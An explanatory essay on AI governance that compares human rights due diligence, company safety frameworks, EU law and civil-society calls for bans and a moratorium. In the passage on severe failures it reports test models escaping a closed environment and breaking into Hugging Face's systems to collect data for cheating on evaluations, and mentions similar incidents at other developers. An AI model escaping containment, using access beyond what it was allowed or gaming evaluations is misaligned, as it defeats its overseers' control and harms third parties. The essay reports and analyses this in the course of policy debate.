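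The companies lost points partly for not matching the researchers' own idea of a good framework, since the benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also took part in the scoring. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice. Some policies have also changed since the scoring. But the researchers published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so anyone can check them.

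The most damaging result is that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the greatest risk they are prepared to accept. Many thresholds also rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a company would accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a million deaths. Capability thresholds let a developer act without knowing the probability of a disaster, but they do not show that its safeguards have made that probability low enough.

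Vague wording also weakens enforcement. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises only that it "may consider" pausing development, it would be hard to show that it broke that promise. The law may even give cautious lawyers a reason to make the next version of a framework vaguer.

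### Systemic risks in the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers safety and fundamental rights in one document but treats them differently. Its safety chapter lists four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories consider fundamental rights as part of a wider search for other systemic risks, together with public health, safety, public security and society as a whole.

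The code's safety measures apply to a risk to rights only if it is also a systemic risk. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The million deaths would come under a listed risk, so the developer would have to assess that risk and explain its approach in the framework that, according to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give to the EU's AI Office.

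The code would probably not help the 50,000 claimants, because a developer could reasonably conclude that errors at one benefits office are not a systemic risk of the model. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems suit their case better, because they cover decisions about public benefits and place duties on both the supplier of the system and the office that uses it. Dividing the work this way is sensible, provided that both parts are enforced.

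### The dispute over speculative harm

Some human rights groups doubt that catastrophic risk deserves this much attention. In May 2023 more than 350 AI professionals, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Amnesty International's *Global* (2023) responded by objecting that these companies were building the technology themselves, and urged them to carry out human rights due diligence.

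AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, has developed the objection furthest. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously. They object to multiplying a small probability of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, because any harm to people alive now then looks trivial and a large enough benefit can outweigh a violation of someone's rights. They add that the probabilities are only experts' opinions about unprecedented events.

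This is a strong objection to calculations about extinction, but it is weaker against the example of a million deaths. That example counts no future generations, and under plausible assumptions the benefit claimants can come first. The objection also doesn't apply directly to capability thresholds, which don't require anyone to multiply probabilities by deaths.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. Ten per cent over five years is about 2% a year, roughly 200 times the probability in the example. But a financial loss above $100 billion counted as a catastrophe even if nobody died, and, according to the study, biases may have inflated the estimates.

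AlgorithmWatch also suspects the companies' motives. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that executives began to warn of future disaster when politicians were working on discrimination and deepfakes, and that the warnings made those problems look small. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the industry's warning in September 2023 and praised the companies' voluntary rules moments later. His evidence is mostly about timing, and he doubts that the companies planned the strategy together. Even if they benefited from the warnings, the risk would be no smaller.

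The warnings also come from outside the industry. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said he shared insiders' concern that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and asked for internationally agreed red lines and independent verification, according to Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026). A week later he called companies' self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" for preventing either existing harms or models that get around human safeguards, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). Türk shares AlgorithmWatch's distrust of the companies, and complained that a handful of men hold "almost unlimited power over AI", according to Citizen Digital's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*.

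Severe failures had begun by then. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to collect data that would help them cheat on evaluations. The company later said it would revisit its Preparedness Framework.

Euronews reports that Anthropic, Meta and other companies have described similar incidents during testing. These incidents show that loss of control over a model is no longer hypothetical. They also give developers some near misses to learn from, which weakens the claim that there is no track record. They don't establish how likely a million deaths are.

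Domino and Weedon object to descriptions of the Hugging Face incident that treat the model as solely responsible, such as Reuters's "rogue" agent and the BBC's "out-of-control AI". An independent investigation did not cover governance but still described several human design decisions that had contributed to the incident. OpenAI also acknowledged that an internal team had noticed an agent from the experiment accessing the internet in May.

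Their reading exposes a weakness in relying on capability thresholds, which can show that a model is dangerous but don't ensure that anyone acts when a team notices a problem. Safety frameworks can assign that responsibility, yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. HRDD makes senior managers responsible from the start, and attribution would have been simple here because OpenAI was running the test itself, with no customer involved. Those managers would still have needed to know how to contain the agents, and the OECD offers only general advice on that.

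## The case for regulating by rights instead of risk

HRDD and safety frameworks both begin with an estimate of harm, and a company does more where the estimate is higher. Some human rights groups object to this because people have rights whether the risk to them is high or low. Their argument is a good one against laws that protect people only above a certain level of risk, but it is weaker against HRDD, which many of the same groups want companies to carry out. It also gives little guidance on general-purpose models, which have no single use to permit or forbid.

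### Access Now's argument

The digital rights organisation Access Now made an early case for regulating by rights in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, published in 2021 shortly before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. In a white paper, the Commission had suggested special rules for "high-risk" systems. With a few exceptions, a system would count as high-risk only if it was used in a risky sector, such as health, and in a way likely to create significant risks.

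Access Now begins with the idea that a right is an entitlement a person holds at every level of risk. It quotes the EU's data protection authorities, who wrote that people's data rights "should be respected regardless of the level of the risks". On this view, a company that weighs its own operational risks against people's rights has misunderstood what rights are.

The argument is also about incentives. The Commission's approach relied on companies to assess their own systems, and a company that wants to sell a product gains by understating its risks.

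A harmful system could also escape scrutiny if it were mistakenly graded "low risk". One of Access Now's examples is software that guesses people's gender from their faces, which many people consider trivial although it systematically misgenders trans and gender non-conforming people. If a shop had installed a screen that used this software to choose advertisements for passers-by, it would probably have had no special duties under the white paper's test, because retail is not an obviously risky sector. Access Now wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that anyone developing or deploying an AI system, in any sector, would have to show through a human rights impact assessment that the system did not violate rights.

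Finally, Access Now argues that safeguards cannot make some uses of AI acceptable. Its examples include remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, as well as gender detection and other behavioural prediction. Greater accuracy would not fix a system that follows everyone through a city, and might make it worse. Access Now and 61 other organisations therefore asked the EU to ban certain uses, most urgently biometric mass surveillance.

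A competent, independent regulator could address the worries about incentives and mistakes by grading systems itself, but the claims about entitlements and bans would hold even if every grade were correct.

### The GDPR and the AI Act

Access Now's model was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Leufer and Hidvegi, who had both worked on AI policy at Access Now, developed the comparison in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* (2024), after the EU had settled the AI Act. They argue that the Act abandons the GDPR's rights-based approach and therefore protects human rights less effectively. They also expect other countries to copy the Act.

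Under the GDPR, people can ask any organisation the law covers, from a dentist to a search engine, for a copy of the data it holds about them and have errors corrected. Only some of an organisation's duties depend on risk, such as what it must do after a data breach. The AI Act bans a short list of practices, places detailed duties on a longer list of high-risk uses, and imposes few duties on most other systems. A person's protection under the Act therefore depends largely on how it classifies the system.

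The AI Act dropped the white paper's sector test but kept some self-assessment of risk. Under the version adopted in 2024, a supplier whose system is on the high-risk list can avoid most of the duties if it documents its conclusion that the system poses no significant risk. Campaigners also wanted broader bans. Access Now complains in *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* that the Act leaves the most dangerous uses legal and exempts police and migration authorities from transparency rules.

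The contrast between the two laws is less sharp than Leufer and Hidvegi suggest. *Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) argues that rights in both laws work in practice as tools for managing risk and balancing interests. Under the GDPR, for example, a company may process personal data without consent for its own "legitimate interests" unless the person's interests or rights override them, and the company makes that judgement first. Vargas and De Gregorio also see the two approaches converging, but because the EU increasingly bases risk regulation on values such as fundamental rights. Some critics want the opposite reform, including Ebers, whose *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* looks for ways to bring the AI Act closer to a real risk-based approach.

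The GDPR's rights apply by default, so a person can invoke them even if nobody has classified the use of their data as risky. This is an advantage over risk-based regulation when a company or regulator has misjudged the risk.

### Whether the objection applies to due diligence

Access Now was attacking laws that sort AI systems by risk, which is easy to mistake for an attack on human rights due diligence. In the same text, it called for mandatory impact assessments "as part of a broader due diligence framework". It also accepted that some form of risk assessment could come afterwards, to decide what should follow from the findings.

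Human rights due diligence (HRDD) avoids the main fault of risk-tiered law, because a company may delay action on a low-ranked impact but must still address it. The worry about self-grading still applies, since the company makes the first judgement.

Access Now has continued to call for both due diligence and bans. In 2024 it wanted companies to follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights when carrying out human rights due diligence, and the UN to identify and prohibit uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, such as predictive policing.

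A campaign over Microsoft shows how rights groups use human rights due diligence. On 7 May 2026, according to EFF, an American digital rights group, five organisations including Access Now and Amnesty International wrote to the company about the Israeli military's use of its technology. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* cites media investigations reporting that an intelligence unit had stored millions of intercepted Palestinian phone calls a day on Microsoft's cloud service. Sources in the unit alleged that the military had used the data to identify bombing targets in Gaza. Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's services in September 2025 but had not disclosed which ones.

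The signatories asked whether Microsoft had carried out heightened HRDD, a more demanding version meant for conflict zones. They also asked whether it had consulted rightsholders or experts acting for them, and how it would provide remedy, including reparations. They wanted it to suspend business with Israeli government bodies and responsibly end the relationship wherever there was evidence that the business contributed to grave abuses. They did not ask for a general halt to its sales of cloud storage or AI services.

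In June, Microsoft announced that it had completed its inquiry and would tighten human rights controls on its work with national security agencies (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*). The letter may have added pressure, but the inquiry had begun the previous year.

Access Now was also calling for outright halts at the time. Its *Business and Human Rights* page records a joint call in June, with Amnesty and more than 200 organisations and individuals, to stop using AI in the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. At a UN dialogue on AI governance in July, Access Now (2026) called for binding legal standards on surveillance technology and AI, and for a halt to AI tools that facilitate violations of human rights or humanitarian law. It did not mention due diligence there, which is consistent with the UNGPs because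 they give states and companies separate duties.

### Two verdicts on the OECD guidance

The Manushya Foundation, a human rights organisation working across Southeast Asia, makes a more radical objection. In *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, Linis-Dinco (2026) rejects classifying human rights violations as risks at all. She worries that this turns violations into probabilities, which companies can manage, mitigate or accept for the sake of progress. She points out that the OECD promotes responsible AI as a source of "competitive advantage", and takes this as a sign that business interests come first.

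Part of this objection does not apply to the OECD guidance. The guidance uses "risk" only for potential impacts, so it does not reduce a violation that has already happened to a probability. Linis-Dinco also criticises the guidance for not mentioning data labellers in countries like the Philippines, but one of its examples concerns labellers harmed by graphic images.

Linis-Dinco's criticism of how the OECD handles government misuse is much stronger. She objects that it only asks companies to "consider" what to do when a state uses their technology for repression. She recalls that the telecoms company Telenor handed over the data of millions of customers in Myanmar to a military junta, which she says used it to hunt people down. A company's duty to consider withdrawing is very weak protection for people in that position. She wants binding global legislation, with taxes on technology billionaires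 to fund community-led accountability mechanisms.

OECD Watch also faults the guidance for not addressing governments as users of AI, and as potential misusers in repressive regimes. But it finds the guidance useful because the text covers aspects of due diligence that many parallel laws and standards miss. It recommends that civil society groups cite the guidance in complaints and policy work to support victims' rights, consultation and remedy.

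OECD Watch's approach is more useful to someone with a complaint today, because citing the guidance can strengthen a case before a National Contact Point. Citing it would do little against a government determined to use AI for repression, and Linis-Dinco is right that people need enforceable law in that situation.

### Red lines for fossil fuels

Some legal scholars make a similar argument about climate change. Surya Deva objects that the UNGPs do not address whether companies with certain business models can respect human rights. An oil company could assess its impacts, consult people living near its wells, publish a thorough report and still open another oil field.

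Consulting the people affected is as difficult as it is for an engineered pandemic, and many of them are not yet born. It is also hard to say when one company's emissions are large enough to count as contributing to the harm.

The proposed answer is a red line under which governments would prohibit new fossil fuel projects and extensions of existing ones. Studies have found that the fields and mines already operating contain enough carbon to exceed the budget for limiting warming to 2°C. Supporters would keep due diligence alongside the ban. The ban would make due diligence clearer, because a company that opened a new field would plainly be contributing to the harm.

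HRDD for frontier AI has a similar weakness. A developer could check every customer carefully without seriously asking whether it should build a more capable model. The OECD raises that question but leaves the decision to the developer.

The policy is harder to transfer to AI. Oil does its damage when customers use it as intended, whereas most uses of a general-purpose model are harmless. Scientists can also estimate how much more carbon the atmosphere can take, but nobody has calculated a comparable limit for AI capabilities.

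### Where rights have to be weighed

Only some rights are strictly "non-negotiable", the term Access Now uses for rights in general. Nobody may torture or enslave a person for any purpose, but a government may restrict privacy or free expression if the law allows it and the restriction is proportionate. In broad terms, a court asks whether the restriction has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would do, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion.

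Courts have applied this test to live facial recognition, the technology that Access Now most wanted to ban. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England ruled that police in South Wales had used it unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. But the judges agreed with a lower court that the intrusion on the man who brought the case had been proportionate. A rights-based approach can therefore end with the technology being allowed under better rules. A permanent ban would need a legislature to decide that no rules could be good enough.

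Proportionality still differs from the risk grading that Access Now attacked. Whoever restricts a right has to justify the restriction, and showing that harm is unlikely isn't enough.

Regulators also have to set priorities because they cannot inspect every AI system with equal care. Palumbo (2025) explains in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* that the risk-based approach has been popular since the GDPR negotiations because it makes duties scalable and proportionate. Human rights bodies use it too. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the UN human rights office wants supervisors to have the power to investigate and enforce rules in higher-risk contexts, including by requiring independent audits of high-risk systems.

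The data protection authorities quoted by Access Now had already described a sensible way to combine these views. Risk can determine how much checking a system gets, while people keep the same rights regardless. A regulator might never inspect the shop's advertising screen, but a person it misgendered could still complain. This approach resolves much of the dispute and fits fairly well with HRDD.

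General-purpose models are a harder problem. The AI Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer could break that rule with a model that also translates letters and writes code. The ban binds the employer but does not help the developer decide whether to release the model.

Access Now's reversed burden of proof has the same difficulty. A developer could perhaps show that a tool for sorting job applications respects people's rights, but not that everything millions of users might do with a general-purpose model would. Regulators who applied the requirement literally would have to block the release of every such model. To relax it, they would need some way to decide which dangers mattered most, which would itself be a risk assessment.

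### ECNL's middle position

ECNL offered a compromise in 2021. In ECNL's *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights*, every system starts with a human rights impact assessment. A regulator or independent expert oversees it, so the developer does not grade itself, and affected communities contribute. The assessors begin with questions much like those of a proportionality test, and the result decides what happens next:

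- **Ban.** Governments permanently prohibit systems that are inherently incompatible with human rights, the rule of law or democracy. ECNL's examples include facial recognition that can lead to unlawful mass surveillance, and risk assessment tools for criminal justice.
- **Moratorium.** Governments temporarily prohibit systems with severe impacts, then order a second assessment. A permanent ban has to be a genuine possibility at that point, if not the default.
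- **Further regulation.** Assessors place all other systems on one of at least five risk levels, each with its own safeguards. Developers and users must put these in place before deployment and carry out mandatory HRDD.

The risk level depends on the system's design, the severity of its impact, the company's compliance mechanisms, how easily someone can trace harm to its cause, and the prospects for remedy. When a risk is too uncertain to measure, assessors should treat it as higher.

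This approach meets most of Access Now's objections and still gives regulators a way to set priorities. It also handles the case of the pensioners defrauded by an anonymous user better than HRDD alone, because harm that is hard to trace and remedy would raise the model's risk level before release.

A frontier model would do badly on several of these criteria because it has a vast number of users, a high potential for misuse and effects that are hard to trace. Most such models would probably reach the top level or fall under a moratorium, so the scheme would do little to help a regulator tell a fairly safe model from a very dangerous one. ECNL also left open how much weight each criterion should carry.

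In *Innovation thrives when rights come first*, its later submission to the UK parliamentary inquiry, ECNL asked for an independent agency that would continuously assess risks, impacts and mitigation. Continuous assessment would suit models that change after release, but the agency would still need technical tests of what those models can do.

### The call for a moratorium

In a statement dated 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts applied the idea of a red line to frontier AI itself (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). They want governments to stop the development, financing and sale of frontier models immediately and to begin negotiating a binding international agreement (statement reproduced in Media Rights Agenda, *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium*,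 2026). The signatories include members of IFEX, an international network of free-expression groups.

Advocates of a halt to new frontier models give two kinds of reason. Some concern harm that is already happening, including mass fraud, surveillance, misinformation and the loss of entry-level jobs. Others concern control: experts warn of an existential threat, developers themselves accept the need to slow down, and companies have returned to rapid development after each warning. The evidence of present harm justifies strict regulation, but doesn't by itself show that a halt is the right remedy, since fraudsters could keep using existing models. The concern about control supports a halt more directly.

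Media Rights Agenda and the other signatories would lift the moratorium only after five conditions had been met:

- Independent assessors certify advanced models before release, against international safety and human rights standards.
- Companies disclose their spending on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies carry out mandatory human rights and environmental due diligence, with civil and criminal liability for companies and executives.
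- Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself) that could outrun containment.
- Governments impose strict controls in critical sectors such as health and finance.

HRDD is therefore part of the plan for ending the moratorium. The prohibition on dangerous capabilities resembles a capability threshold in a safety framework, but governments would set it and companies could not revise it. The signatories define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with "the potential to cause severe or widespread harm". Even this demand would require a risk assessment to decide which models meet that definition.

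Other human rights advocates want something less sweeping. On 2 October, 80 organisations and experts endorsed *Centering human rights in AI governance*, an open letter from MAP-AI, a project run by GNI and a research centre at National Law University Delhi. The signatories want governments to base AI rules on international human rights law, but to tailor them narrowly and develop them through open processes. They also want leading AI companies to adopt the UNGPs and OECD guidelines or implement them more fully. They favour several overlapping initiatives over a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator. GNI's members include large technology companies, which may help to explain the milder demands, but free-expression groups also take seriously the risk that urgent rules could give governments too much power.

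The advocates have also moved closer together on catastrophic risk. In 2024 Access Now dismissed "science fiction risks that will never materialize", a harsher judgement than AlgorithmWatch's. By September 2026 Evan Greer, the director of Fight for the Future, which had signed the Microsoft letter with Access Now, was urging people to believe the industry's warnings about its technology but distrust its policy advice. Her *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) asks for strict regulation that does not undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies, both of which a long moratorium could do.

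In the UK, Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) calls on the prime minister to introduce mandatory obligations throughout the life of an AI system, an independent regulator, and a ban on AI that is fundamentally incompatible with human rights.

On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In their complaint, the groups compare AI with other industries that make unsafe products, and cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings about the danger.
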